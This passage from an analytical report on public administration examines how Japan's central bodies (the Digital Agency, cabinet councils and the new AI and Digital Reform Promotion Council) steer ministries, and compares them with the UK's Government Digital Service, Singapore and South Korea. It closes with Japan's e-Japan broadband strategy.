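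The agency did better where it had something to offer ministries. By March 2025 about 42,400 officials were using its standard office computers and network, which it estimated had cut running costs by 22%. Ministries were slower to move their own systems to the shared government cloud. The finance ministry found that the agency would have moved 28 of its own 37 candidate systems by the end of fiscal 2024, while the other ministries together would have moved 63 of 742. Timing explains part of the gap, because ministries decide case by case when a system is due for replacement. But 54% of the IT officials who answered the survey said they had no overall plan for the move or did not know how far it had progressed.

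The Diet has since required ministries by law to consider using the cloud, which suggests that the budget alone had not been enough to persuade them. The savings from the move are also unclear. The agency said in its March 2026 evaluation that it could not yet track the total costs of all the systems before and after they moved.

Consolidation made spending harder for outsiders to track, at least at first. The government used to publish the costs of every system on an "IT dashboard". By 2024 it no longer did so in that form, and a single review sheet covered the whole consolidated budget. The finance ministry objected that this prevented effective review of individual systems. According to its follow-up, the government then began publishing actual costs and separate review sheets for ministries' systems. This is a fairly clear case of an audit changing what a central body did, though the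 change restored a kind of disclosure that had existed before the agency.

### The agriculture ministry's application service

The agriculture ministry runs a common application service, eMAFF, through which farmers, companies and local governments can submit forms online. It went into full operation in fiscal 2022 and covered all of the ministry's procedures, about 3,300, meeting the ministry's target of putting 100% of them online. The ministry also aimed to receive 60% of applications online by fiscal 2025.

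The Digital Agency's published review concentrated on use. The agency asked the ministry to measure online use of the 3,300 procedures, judge from this whether they were needed, and follow up where use was low. It also asked the ministry to justify the running costs, show how many of its software licences were in use, and draw up a plan to reduce spending. These are sensible requests that a ministry reviewing itself would have had good reason to avoid.

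Outside experts examined the service at a public review in autumn 2024. They saw no sign that use was rising and called for a fundamental overhaul. They also wanted the Digital Agency to go further and tell all ministries to scale back or stop systems whose benefits fell short.

The agriculture ministry never produced the figures on use, according to *行政手続のDX推進に関する調査* (2026), a study of 18 agricultural schemes by inspectors from the internal affairs ministry (総務省). Sixteen of the schemes could use eMAFF, but the inspectors found no use in six of those. A chapter of the full report, *手続の DX 推進のための組織体制の状況*, describes how the agriculture ministry lost track of use. The ministry had promised to update a public scorecard every quarter but stopped after April 2021. Its regional offices could see which organisations had accounts but not which procedures they used. Counting was also difficult because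 applications went to different levels of government, and the ministry had never agreed with the other levels on how to count them.

(The inspectors' summary also gives an online usage rate of 0.3%. That figure says little about the finished service, because the summary dates it to fiscal 2020 and the ministry's earlier outline of the study to fiscal 2021, both before full operation began.)

The agriculture ministry (農林水産省) changed course even without the data. It designed a successor to its eMAFF online application system, limited to about 600 procedures, in principle those with at least 100 applications. It blamed the old system's problems partly on the inclusion of rarely used procedures and partly on licence fees that rose with the number of users. The ministry scheduled the changeover for October 2026 and the old system's closure for March 2027 (*次期オンライン申請システムへの移行と現行eMAFF申請の稼働終了のお知らせ*,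 2026).

It is hard to say how much the agency contributed to this outcome. The smaller system fits what the agency had asked for, but the outside experts also wanted an overhaul, the cabinet's basic plan for agriculture called for one in April 2025, and the rising fees gave the ministry its own reason to act. The ministry failed to comply with the agency's specific demand for data, even though the agency held the ministry's IT budget, and work on the successor went ahead anyway.

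The agency could have withheld the money until the data arrived, but that would have left farmers with the older, more expensive system for longer, so the threat may not have been very credible. A body that holds the budget for a public service often faces this problem, because withholding money hurts users as much as it hurts the ministry. The threat is more credible before a system exists, because nobody depends on it yet.

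In June 2025 the cabinet adopted a stricter rule that ministries should in principle neither request nor spend money for a project if the agency cannot confirm that its costs and benefits are reasonable. A year later the inspectors gave the agency milder advice, asking it to support the agriculture ministry, check that the ministry set proper targets and keep pressing for action.

### The UK's spending controls

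The UK left IT budgets with its departments but made them get permission to spend. After the May 2010 election, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, froze new IT projects above £1 million unless it approved them. Its minister, Francis Maude, turned the freeze into permanent controls. These controls had a firmer basis than a Japanese recommendation because they were a condition of the Treasury's permission to spend. An official who went ahead without approval risked having auditors treat the spending as irregular.

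In 2011 the Cabinet Office set up the Government Digital Service (GDS), a team of designers and engineers. GDS reviewed departments' digital projects under these controls, with reviewers who could write software themselves. It also built software for departments, such as the single government website GOV.UK, which opened in 2012.

The Cabinet Office also abolished the post of cross-government chief information officer. In McCallion's *Cabinet Office axes top CIO role*, Mike Bracken, the head of GDS, says such officers had become "quasi-procurement and contract managers" because outside suppliers held so much of the government's data.

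The government credited digital and technology work across departments with saving £1.7 billion in 2014–15 alone. *Digital transformation in government*, a 2017 report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for parliament, cited a government estimate that the spending controls themselves had saved £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016. The auditors thought the strict early controls had helped, but that GDS was finding it harder to both check and support departments. They also warned that its remit was becoming too broad and its accountability unclear.

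Estimates of this kind need some caution because they count the saving from a refusal as the difference between what a department asked for and what it finally spent. A department that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs, which creates a saving that isn't real. Some refused projects also come back a year later under another name. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss the UK figures altogether, because they also reflect real changes, such as breaking up very large IT contracts.

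GDS could also make a project worse. England's new system for paying farm subsidies cost £215 million instead of the planned £155 million, and in March 2015 the government had to go back to paper forms because the online application did not work properly. The National Audit Office found that changes the Cabinet Office required through its spending controls had made the programme more innovative and riskier. Unlike Japan's agriculture ministry, the British department did what the centre wanted, and this contributed to the bad result, so steering is useful only if the people at the centre know enough about the work.

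### How GDS lost influence

Maude left the Cabinet Office after the 2015 election, and Bracken resigned a few months later along with several colleagues. GDS had lost its political protection, although the government promised it £450 million that autumn.

Verify, an online identity service that GDS built for the whole government, showed how little this money could achieve. GDS hoped it would have 25 million users by 2020, but according to the National Audit Office it had 3.6 million by February 2019. Departments had found it hard to use for their own services, and the tax authority kept its own system. Although GDS could make spending difficult for departments, it could not make a large department depend on a product that the department thought was worse.

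The government then divided the work. In 2018 it moved data policy to the culture ministry. In 2021 it gave digital strategy and the spending controls to a new Central Digital and Data Office, leaving GDS mainly to build shared services. Both bodies remained in the Cabinet Office until July 2024, when a new government moved them to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department merged them as GDS in January 2025. The UK, like Germany, now has digital policy in an ordinary ministry, although the UK ministry has to check the spending of departments of equal rank.

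The *State of Digital Government Review*, which the department published in January 2025, described poor results after fifteen years of these arrangements. The public sector was spending over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employed nearly 100,000 digital and data specialists, but 28% of central government's systems were outdated "legacy" technology in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The review estimated that full digitisation could save £45 billion a year. It attributed the poor results to problems with leadership, structure, measurement, talent and funding, and found that the government favoured funding new programmes over maintaining and replacing existing systems.

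The new government commissioned the review while arguing for a stronger digital centre, so it had a reason to stress past failures. But the point about maintenance is convincing. Approval controls apply only when a department wants to buy something, so reviewers have nothing to refuse when it lets an old system decay. A body that holds the budget can at least move money towards replacing old systems, if it knows which ones they are.

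### A fund for work that crosses ministries

Japan's Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) pays for research that no single ministry would be likely to organise. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, has run it since fiscal 2014 with staff in the Cabinet Office. Ministries gave up roughly 4% of their science promotion budgets to create a pool of about ¥50 billion a year. Of this, 35% went to medical research under a separate headquarters and the rest to SIP. SIP is one of the clearest Japanese cases of a prime-ministerial body controlling money, because the funds left the ministries.

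The council chooses a set of themes for about five years. For each theme it appoints a programme director, usually from a company or university, who draws up a research plan with the ministries concerned. The money then goes through the Cabinet Office and the funding agencies to the research teams. The council's expert members sit on a governing board that evaluates every theme each year and can raise or cut its funding for the next. This resembles the mixed arrangement that did well in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, except that here the small group also has a fund to reward cooperation.

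Automated driving is a good example because no ministry could have managed it alone. The police regulate drivers, the transport ministry regulates vehicles and roads, the economy ministry is responsible for carmakers, and the communications ministry assigns radio frequencies. SIP brought these bodies together with competing manufacturers to work on things they all needed, including detailed three-dimensional road maps. In 2016 carmakers and mapping firms set up a joint company to make the maps. The carmakers might eventually have shared the cost without the programme, since making separate maps would have wasted money, but a common fund probably made it easier to start.

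The programme's evaluations check whether a theme is meeting its technical goals and whether anyone plans to use the results. They are weaker evidence of whether the programme steers ministries, partly because the council that chose the themes also supplies the evaluators, and partly because a ministry can offer the fund a project that it would have paid for anyway. To detect steering, evaluators would have to look at what ministries were planning before a theme began and what they continued to fund after it ended.

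The third phase of SIP began in fiscal 2023 with 14 themes and about ¥28 billion a year. Directors now have to assess the readiness of the rules, the business case, public acceptance and the workforce as well as the technology, which suggests that the council had noticed a problem with getting research results used. A research fund can pay for evidence that a regulation should change, but the ministry responsible still has to change it. SIP is also small, at well under 1% of the government's spending on science and technology, so ministries can cooperate with it without altering much else.

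### Does central approval slow down good projects?

Officials in line ministries often complain that central reviewers delay good projects as well as bad ones. The complaint is self-interested but partly true, because reviewers have to examine a project before they can tell whether it is good. Review is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping bad projects outweighs the harm of delaying good ones.

Suppose a share b of projects is bad, reviewers catch a share s of those, and stopping one saves L. Every good project waits d months, at a cost of c per month in lost benefits. Ignoring the reviewers' salaries, approval is worthwhile when b × s × L is greater than (1 − b) × d × c. If one project in ten is bad, reviewers catch half of those, each would have wasted £10 million, and delaying a good project costs £200,000 a month, then approval pays for itself as long as the wait is shorter than about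 2.8 months. (These are invented numbers, and the formula leaves out any improvement that reviewers make to good projects or any damage of the kind seen in the English farm-payments programme.)

Governments know much more about the money central approval saves than about the harm its delays cause. The centre can announce the saving from a refused contract, while the harm from a three-month delay is spread among people who never learn that a service could have opened earlier. Published savings therefore tend to make central approval look better than it is. But ministries that expect a review may drop their worst ideas before anyone sees them, and the figures leave out that benefit too.

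Central bodies can avoid much of the delay by concentrating on large projects. Japan's finance ministry found that 11 of the 1,059 systems in the consolidated budget in fiscal 2022 cost ¥10 billion or more each and accounted for 35% of the spending. Another 737 cost less than ¥100 million each and accounted for 3%. A government could exempt these small systems from full review and still examine 97% of the money. A short check would be worth keeping to find duplicates that could be merged and security risks, which can be serious even in a cheap system.

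The objection is strongest for urgent work on a fast-moving technology, because each month of delay does more harm. If c doubles in the example above, the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 1.4 months. A ministry that needs to protect hospital networks against a newly capable AI model, or a safety institute that needs computing time to test one, could easily lose more from a three-month delay than from some wasteful spending. For such work it makes more sense to release a limited sum at once and review the project while the money is being spent. The Digital Agency already has the authority to do this. The risk, as the agriculture ministry's case shows, is that the project may be too far along to stop by the time reviewers ask for evidence.

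## Staff, attention and continuity

A body that can refuse to fund projects needs staff who can judge them. In Japan, many of these staff come from the ministries that propose the projects, and they expect to return there. The body also needs some of the prime minister's time, which dozens of other bodies also seek, and the next prime minister may not give the body any.

### How secondment works

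To staff a new headquarters, the Cabinet Secretariat or the Cabinet Office usually asks the ministries concerned for officials rather than hiring its own. These officials typically come for about two years. Some move to the centre full time, while others also keep a job in their home ministry. The home ministry usually chooses their next post and has a large say in their promotion.

The Cabinet Secretariat has grown a lot, largely by drawing on ministry officials. Kamimura counted 377 permanent posts there in fiscal 2000 and 1,098 in 2016. Over the same period, the number of ministry officials with a temporary second appointment there rose from 445 to 1,645, or three-fifths of the 2016 total. The ministries' share is actually higher, since seconded officials also fill many of the permanent posts.

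Secondment lets a headquarters open within weeks, and Kamimura links the Secretariat's reliance on temporary staff to its short deadlines. Secondment also brings in people who know the ministries. An official from the health ministry will know which division deals with hospital security, whether its objections are serious, and whom to call to settle them. After returning to the ministry, the official can explain to colleagues what the headquarters was trying to do.

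But an official who helps the headquarters win a dispute with the health ministry will soon be working for that ministry. SGI's *Sensemaking*, another chapter of the governance rating, describes an ethos among Japanese officials of protecting their ministry's interests and following their department's existing stance. If each member of a drafting team protects one ministry's interests, the team practises negative coordination inside a single office, and ministers may never learn what it left out.

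The prospect of promotion can also give officials a reason to side with the centre. Kamimura describes how the finance ministry traditionally gave its top post to only one member of each year's intake. Under Abe, three members of the 1977 intake held it in succession, one of whom had been Abe's private secretary. Kamimura concludes that after several appointments like this, senior officials lost the courage to resist. Officials who are afraid to object may also be afraid to report bad news. But the bureau that gave the prime minister this influence covers only senior posts, which a 35-year-old on loan to a headquarters would not reach for many years.

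Frequent rotation also means that a headquarters loses staff who know the background to its decisions. If everyone stays two years and arrivals are evenly spread, half the staff leave each year and the average member has been there for one year. Nobody who drafted a three-year plan is still there when it ends to explain its targets. The files may record what the ministries agreed, but probably not which ministries made concessions or what they got in return.

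It is less clear how much technical knowledge is lost through rotation when the technology changes quickly. According to a government paper of October 2026, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, and newer measurements show faster growth. Even at the seven-month rate, that length would grow roughly elevenfold during a two-year posting. Much of what an official knew about AI models on arrival would be out of date by the end of the posting, even if the official then stayed. Rotation does more harm by removing people who have learned to follow the field and can tell quickly whether a new model matters.

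### The Digital Agency's first years

The Digital Agency was meant to avoid these problems, but it began with much the same kind of staff. *The first year of Japan’s Digital Agency*, a Pacific Forum commentary by Raymond Yamamoto and Karen Ejersbo Iversen, reports that ministries had lent about two-thirds of its 700 staff and the rest came from companies. At first the agency could not hire its own permanent staff because they had to have passed the central civil service examinations. Yamamoto and Iversen thought that most of the temporary staff, whether from ministries or companies, remained loyal to the organisation they would return to. The pandemic also gave them few chances to get to know one another.

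Some of the private-sector specialists took senior positions outside the normal hierarchy without knowing how a ministry works. The agency had inherited officer posts and advisory bodies from earlier organisations, so it was unclear who reported to whom. Its first chief digital officer, Ishikura Yōko, left after seven months for health reasons. The agency's motto was "Government as a Start-Up", but officials have to document their decisions in case an auditor asks about them, whereas start-ups can release a product and fix it later.

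Divided loyalty was probably only part of the problem, because the agency's 700 people would have struggled with their workload even if all of them had been loyal. Besides coordinating the ministries, they were responsible for the national identity card, common standards for local government systems and a shared registry of basic data. SGI attributes the slow progress to a shortage of money and staff and to resistance from other ministries.

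Yamamoto and Iversen found that the agency also benefited from the departure of Suga, who announced his resignation three days after it opened. With less political pressure, it had time to settle down and do work that attracts little publicity, such as creating a common technical design for government systems. They still thought the agency needed the prime minister's active backing because it had few allies. Both findings can hold if the agency needed that backing mostly in disputes with ministries and could build its own products better when left alone.

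GovInsider's *GovMesh Digest*, based on a presentation by the agency's chief product and strategy officer, Mizushima Sōta, reports that the agency had 1,013 staff by 2025, with 43% from the private sector and 44% from public administration. Judging by the rough shares for 2022, the number from companies had nearly doubled, from about 230 to 440, while the number from government had barely changed, so the agency grew mostly by recruiting outside the ministries.

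The agency also changed how its staff worked together. In 2021 a director ran the team for MyNa Portal, the website where residents use government services, and outsourced the development. In 2023 a separate product team built a trial version and collected users' opinions. By 2024 the agency had merged the teams and made the director and a specialist jointly responsible for the product. Specialists now report to a senior person in their own profession as well as to the officials in charge, and designers and engineers make products instead of checking what contractors deliver. After the reorganisation, the average app store rating of a related app rose from 2.2 to 4.2 stars.

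The ratings suggest that the agency got better at making software, but they are weak evidence of whether ministries follow its lead. The campaign against floppy disks is more relevant. About 1,900 legal provisions had specified outdated technology such as floppy disks. The agency declared the campaign a success in July 2024, as part of a wider effort that revised 4,365 provisions. Ministries changed their rules because the centre asked them to, but few probably had strong objections, so the campaign shows that the agency could steer changes to many rules when resistance was fairly light.

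### Too many councils for one prime minister

Adding staff doesn't give the prime minister more time. According to the Kantei's minutes, Japan's cabinet dealt with 34 items in 11 minutes on 26 December 2025, an average of less than 20 seconds each. SGI describes cabinet meetings as traditionally get-togethers to sign documents. Ministers and officials settle the substance beforehand, so the pace doesn't mean the cabinet decided carelessly. A coordination body therefore needs the prime minister's attention before the meeting.

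The number of bodies competing for this attention has grown quickly. Jiji Press' *Japan Reducing Govt Councils* (2025) reported that the Cabinet Secretariat had 88 councils headed by the prime minister or the chief cabinet secretary in November 2025, up from 39 in January 2015. Its staff grew only by a factor of 1.4 in about ten years, to around 1,550, so the number of staff per council fell from about 28 to 18. Many of them work on other things, such as intelligence and crisis management, so only the direction of that change is informative. Some officials serve several councils and have to keep reporting on ones that no longer meet.

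Some of these councils had stopped meeting. One on the future of education had been dormant since making a proposal in April 2023, and ministers had not met in person about hay fever since October 2023. Keeping all the councils active would be impossible. The digital reform council that Prime Minister Kishida set up in 2023 met 14 times in about two years and nine months. If all 88 councils had met as often, the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary, one of whom would chair each council, would have had to attend between eight and nine meetings a week on top of their other work.

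Crowding should also weaken the councils that do meet, because people at the top are less likely to notice a ministry resisting one council among dozens.

Councils multiply because they are easy to create. A prime minister can announce one within days of a problem reaching the news and show concern with little effort. Closing one later looks like a loss of interest, so successors tend to leave old councils alone and add their own. When Takaichi Sanae became prime minister in October 2025, her government abolished Kishida's headquarters for a "new form of capitalism" and replaced it with one for growth strategy. It also started councils on population, foreign nationals and damage by bears.

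Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara Minoru told parliament that there were too many coordination bodies and that he had ordered a cut (Asia News Network, *Japan’s chief cabinet secretary Kihara orders streamlining of government structure*, 2025). That cut, made in January 2026, followed earlier ones. Abe's government moved some work back to the ministries in 2016, and in 2023 Kōno Tarō, then the minister for administrative reform, led the decision to abolish 17 ministerial councils. One of the councils covered by the cabinet's December 2023 decision had dealt with negotiations for a trade agreement with the European Union that had been in force since February 2019.

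The 2026 cut removed 69 bodies across the Cabinet Secretariat and the Cabinet Office, but the centre gave up less work than that number suggests. The closures listed by the Cabinet Office (内閣府) included the AI Strategy Council and a study group on AI rules, which the AI Strategic Headquarters had already made largely redundant. On the same day, the prime minister created an administrative reform council, also chaired by the prime minister, to take over the work of one that the cabinet had just abolished. A National Intelligence Council, also chaired by the prime minister, followed in the summer (Japan Today, *Japan to launch new intelligence bureau on July 31*, 2026).

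Offices can also remain after interest in their subject has faded. The Cabinet Secretariat's organisation chart for September 2026 still listed at least 29 policy offices under the assistant chief cabinet secretaries for domestic and foreign affairs. One was for the dormant education council, and another was for postal privatisation, which Koizumi got through the Diet in 2005.

The most useful part of the January review is probably the expiry date. The remaining 122 councils lapse at the end of June 2028 unless the government renews them, and new ones are to get a similar deadline. The government will then have to justify keeping a council rather than closing it. But the rule exempts bodies created by law, including the AI Strategic Headquarters, and renewing every council at once would defeat the purpose.

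### The AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council

In June 2026 Takaichi announced that Kishida's digital reform council would become an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which would lead a review of rules across ministries so that they assumed the use of AI. According to the Kantei, she also promised a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to handle overall coordination. In July, the Kantei recorded, Kihara said the new council would have sole charge of carrying out the government's AI and digital transformation, and that its secretariat would move to the Digital Agency to strengthen central coordination. On 20 October the cabinet abolished the old council and created the new one, which took over its unfinished work.

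The old council's office appears on the Cabinet Secretariat's chart for 31 July but not on the one for 1 September, so it apparently left the Secretariat several weeks before its new council existed. The move made the Secretariat smaller but did not reduce the number of councils in the government.

Japan now has two high-level bodies for AI, with different legal foundations and different staff:

| | AI Strategic Headquarters | AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council |
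|---|---|---|
| Created by | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cabinet decision, October 2026 |
| Chair | Prime minister | Chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI and digital reform |
| Ministers | All | Eight, in 13 seats |
| Outside experts | Not members | Ten members |
| Secretariat | Cabinet Office | Digital Agency |
| Main work | AI basic plan | Changing rules, shared digital systems, getting AI into use |

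Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置 デジタル行財政改革会議は廃止し検討引き継ぎ*, matched the council's 13 seats with the list of ministers. Eight people hold them. Furukawa Toshiharu has three, as minister for AI and digital reform, digital minister and minister of state for AI strategy. Akazawa Ryōsei has two, one as economy minister and one for putting AI into use, and Nakatsuka Hiroshi and Fujii Hisayuki also have two each. The number of seats makes the council look broader than it is, but eight people can meet and decide more easily than 13.

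The new council's work overlaps with that of the AI Strategic Headquarters. According to the Kantei, Takaichi told the headquarters on 10 July that the government would overhaul rules across ministries, review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen Japan's AI safety institute. The Kantei also reports that Kihara gave ministers the same three tasks at the council's first meeting on 22 October. The council's discussion paper also proposed using the council's results in the next revision of the AI basic plan, which the headquarters drafts.

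The government has begun to divide the work. Furukawa sent the review of the AI Promotion Act to a working group under the headquarters' expert panel. The council got its own panel, which first met on 24 November to consider which tasks the law should reserve for licensed professionals and who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make. 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点* (2026) reported that the panel was to settle its basic approach to these rules by the end of the year. Neither question requires much knowledge of AI safety, and both involve multiple ministries that license professions.

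There is a reasonable case for this division. The headquarters is too large to meet often and had held five meetings by July 2026. A smaller council can draft rule changes for the whole cabinet to approve. This resembles the arrangement that did well in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, although eight ministers is still a large drafting group. The finance minister has a seat on the council, which helps when a change costs money. Having the chief cabinet secretary as chair takes up less of the prime minister's time, but it may also lead ministries to take the council less seriously.

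The first meeting left little room for designing policy together. It lasted 30 minutes, and nine outside members spoke, according to the meeting record summarised in 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). Even without the ministers' reports, each member would have had little more than three minutes. Meetings like this can launch or approve work, but the negotiation has to take place among officials and in smaller groups.

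One of the nine, Nakamuro Makiko of Keio University, described well what the council needs to fix. Nakamuro, who had previously served on the government's regulatory reform council, said that the lead ministry was promoting investment in robots and other physical AI while companies could not get permission for trials on the ground. She called these "contradictory decisions" and asked the government to make clear which body was the control tower whenever several ministries share a subject.

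There was some progress before the new council existed. In June Takaichi complained that rules restricted trials of walking robots even on pavements, and in August the National Police Agency revised its criteria for road-use permits, according to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*. The agency made this concrete but narrow concession within about two months. The credit therefore belongs mainly to the regulatory reform council and the prime minister's public support.

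The new council's agenda also shows how limited attention forces a government to choose. Kihara gave priority to three of the five themes in its discussion paper: a picture of an AI-based society in 2030, principles for reform, and faster adoption. He left stronger AI governance until after the new year. The working group on the AI Promotion Act was going ahead separately, so the council's crowded agenda did not stop work on AI risks. The delay would be worrying if the council were the only body doing that work.

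The arrangement depends heavily on Furukawa, who now oversees both secretariats and can stop them from duplicating work. Until the reshuffle of 17 September 2026, Onoda Kimi was the AI minister and Matsumoto Hisashi the digital minister. Matsumoto was also responsible for cybersecurity, administrative reform and the civil service (内閣官房, 2026). If a later reshuffle splits the posts again, two ministers will have overlapping instructions and separate staffs, and Nakamuro's question about the control tower will apply to AI policy itself.

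The division is sensible, but nothing in the council's design makes it last. Explicitly assigning the AI Promotion Act and the safety institute to the headquarters, and the reform of other rules to the council, would remove most of the overlap without another reorganisation. The council's interim report, due by the end of December 2026, will be a first test. If a named ministry committed to dropping a rule it had defended, that would matter much more than another list of principles.

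### Lasting power or the person in office

The AI council's dependence on one minister reflects a wider dispute about how much the power of Japan's centre depends on who holds office. Kamimura argues that the 2001 reforms gave prime ministers power that does not depend on their personality. SGI finds that the reforms greatly increased the centre's capacity, but that using it well depends on the skills of the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary. Kishida had all of Abe's institutions, including the personnel bureau, but relied more on consensus, and SGI says this sometimes caused confusion about his priorities.

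The years from 2006 to 2012 are difficult for Kamimura's argument because Japan had six prime ministers in that time, all with the powers created in 2001. Oguma's *Japan’s Security Policy Making after Political Reforms* covers both this period and Abe's second term, to avoid judging the reforms only by their most successful users. Most of these prime ministers tried to direct security policy from the centre, but some failed because of obstacles the reforms had not removed, such as an upper house under opposition control or a reluctant coalition partner. Prime ministers made major issues of both the relocation of the US air base at Futenma and the right to collective self-defence. Hatoyama Yukio gave up on moving the base out of Okinawa and resigned, while Abe got his security legislation through the Diet.

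Abe tried twice to create a National Security Council, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. He began preparing it in November 2006, soon after first taking office. His coalition lost its upper house majority the following summer, he resigned, and his successor dropped the bill. He created the council in 2013, when he was back in office and his coalition had a majority in both houses. Abe had more experience the second time, but the change in parliament alone could explain much of the difference. Parliamentary control is therefore a third possible explanation, besides institutions and personality, and a coordination body cannot change it.

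A government can leave a strong institution unused. Koizumi relied on Japan's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, a statutory body under the prime minister, to push reforms past the ministries. After winning power in 2009, the Democratic Party of Japan stopped convening the council and set up a National Strategy Unit. According to SGI, the unit lacked the resources for the job. The council still existed in law, and Abe revived it in 2013.

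Kamimura is still right that even weak prime ministers have been able, since 2001, to put a proposal to the cabinet and have their own staff draft it. As a result, they started more policies than their predecessors, whether or not they finished them. A coordination body therefore no longer needs an exceptional prime minister to get a subject onto the agenda, but it still needs one who will stay in office long enough to get a reluctant ministry to act. A prime minister who takes office in September inherits the budget requests that ministries filed in August, and one who leaves a year later never sees most of the first budget's results. Ministries that dislike a policy may expect to outlast the prime minister who sponsored it.

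### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's Smart Nation programme had much more continuity. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong launched it in 2014 with a programme office inside his office. In 2017 the government merged that programme office with digital policy teams from the finance and communications ministries, and also put GovTech, which builds government software, under the prime minister. In October 2023 it moved the whole group to the communications ministry, which became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information in 2024.

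Singapore started its digital government work at the centre, where it could collect functions from several ministries, and handed it to a ministry once the main systems, such as the national digital identity, were in everyday use. The move also put digital government under the ministry responsible for the digital economy, but it made the work a single ministry's responsibility again. GovTech also reverses Japan's form of secondment by posting its own technologists to ministries. They learn how the ministry works, but their profession and their next job are with the central agency, so their incentives are tied to the agency rather than the ministry.

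This design does not explain all of Singapore's continuity. The same party has governed since 1959, and Lee was prime minister from the programme's launch until after the move, so ministries had little reason to hope that the programme would end.

South Korea had the opposite experience. President Moon Jae-in created the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017 to prepare the country for AI and related technologies. The games entrepreneur Chang Byung-gyu led it, and its members included a few ministers but came mostly from outside government. It had a support office with staff on loan, but it was an advisory body that could neither fund ministries nor overrule them. It tried to settle disputes over rules mainly through "hackathons", long discussions in which companies, opponents and officials looked for a compromise.

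This worked best when everyone wanted an agreement. Taxi groups refused to negotiate over ride-sharing because the law was already on their side and they could only lose. The dispute went to the transport ministry and the National Assembly, which in 2020 passed a law that forced Tada, a popular van-hailing service, to stop its main business. Chang had left the previous year, after the committee publicly criticised the government for rigidly applying the 52-hour limit on the working week. He had access to the president, but the committee could not get the labour ministry to change its approach.

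The committee closed in 2022, soon after Moon left office. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, created a committee on digital platform government and then, in 2024, a National AI Committee, which President Lee Jae-myung replaced with a National AI Strategy Committee in 2025. The science ministry has supplied staff for this work throughout, which may allow some continuity of policy. But Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so ministry officials who dislike a presidential committee's plan know roughly how long they would have to wait for a new president.

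## Setting priorities through national plans

Ministries can wait for a prime minister to leave office, but a cabinet-approved plan stays in force afterward. A strategy headquarters also needs little legal authority to write one. But it can be hard to tell from the text whether a plan changes what ministries do or only collects their existing measures.

### From ministry proposals to a cabinet decision

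A Japanese basic plan usually goes through five stages:

1. The secretariat asks ministries for measures. They mostly offer programmes that they already run or want to fund.
2. The secretariat sorts the measures under a few headings, writes an introduction that gives them a common purpose, and negotiates the wording with each ministry.
3. Outside experts comment on the draft.
4. The headquarters approves it.
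5. The cabinet adopts it, and ministries cite it when they ask the finance ministry for money.

The process can fail to set priorities at any of these stages. Ministries don't offer up their own programmes for abolition. The secretariat could delete weak items, but each deletion means an argument with the ministry that proposed the item, while keeping it only adds a line to the plan. Experts tend to see the text late, and many have subjects to add. Once the draft reaches the ministers, removing an item would reopen a settled negotiation, and an hour-long meeting on a plan with 80 items would leave only 45 seconds for each.

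National plans often list measures without ranking them. If there is money for only half of the measures, budget examiners at the finance ministry decide which half, one ministry at a time. The best way to judge a plan is therefore to compare it with what ministries had already announced, and then with what they did and spent afterwards.

### The e-Japan strategy and broadband

The IT Strategic Headquarters adopted its first plan, the e-Japan strategy, in January 2001. The goal was to make Japan the world's most advanced IT nation within five years. Japan was well behind at the time. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *u-Japan政策の背景*, a background paper from late 2004, put internet use in 1999 at 13.4% of the population, compared with 33% in Sweden and 30% in the United States.

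The strategy's targets for 2005 were to make high-speed connections available to 30 million households and ultra-high-speed connections, mostly optical fibre, available to 10 million. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *e-Japan Priority Policy Program*, this was to happen "under the principle of competition and market mechanism", so the government was setting targets largely for companies to meet.

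The country met both targets about two years early. By 2003, 35 million households could get DSL, which carries data over ordinary telephone lines, and 17.7 million could get fibre. The monthly price of DSL fell from ¥7,800 in March 2001 to ¥2,500 in June 2004.

It is much less clear that the headquarters caused this. According to The Japan Times' *State adopts national info tech strategy* (2000), ministers and a private-sector panel put both targets to Prime Minister Mori in November 2000, while the bill to create the statutory headquarters was still before the Diet. An earlier, non-statutory headquarters took part, so the targets did come from the centre. Tillväxtanalys' *IT Promotion by the Japanese Government*, a Swedish study from 2003, records that in 1999 the government had already moved its goal for a nationwide fibre network from 2010 to 2005.

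In *The Political Economies of Broadband Development in Korea and Japan*, Kushida and Oh (2007) trace much of Japan's broadband boom to a dispute over access to telephone exchanges. In 1999 start-ups began selling DSL, which required installing equipment in the exchanges of NTT, the former state monopoly. NTT delayed them and charged high fees because it preferred to sell its own slower service by the minute. In October 2000 the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, warned NTT about this. The communications ministry also made NTT clarify its terms, open its local lines and lease unused fibre to competitors at low prices.

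In September 2001 the technology company Softbank used this access to offer DSL at ¥2,400 a month, about half the going rate, and gave away modems at train stations. NTT and the other providers had to cut their prices. Something similar happened with fibre, which NTT had spent a decade laying with the help of subsidies and state loans. NTT had planned an expensive service until a music broadcaster called Usen began selling fibre connections for about ¥6,000 a month.

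Kushida and Oh give the centre some credit. They write that the political drive to catch up began in July 2000, before the new access rules, and that the basic act gave the ministry a framework for issuing such rules itself. But the ministry had been fighting NTT since the 1980s, so it needed little persuading. The centre probably helped a willing ministry move faster against a powerful company, which is useful but much easier than getting a reluctant ministry to act.

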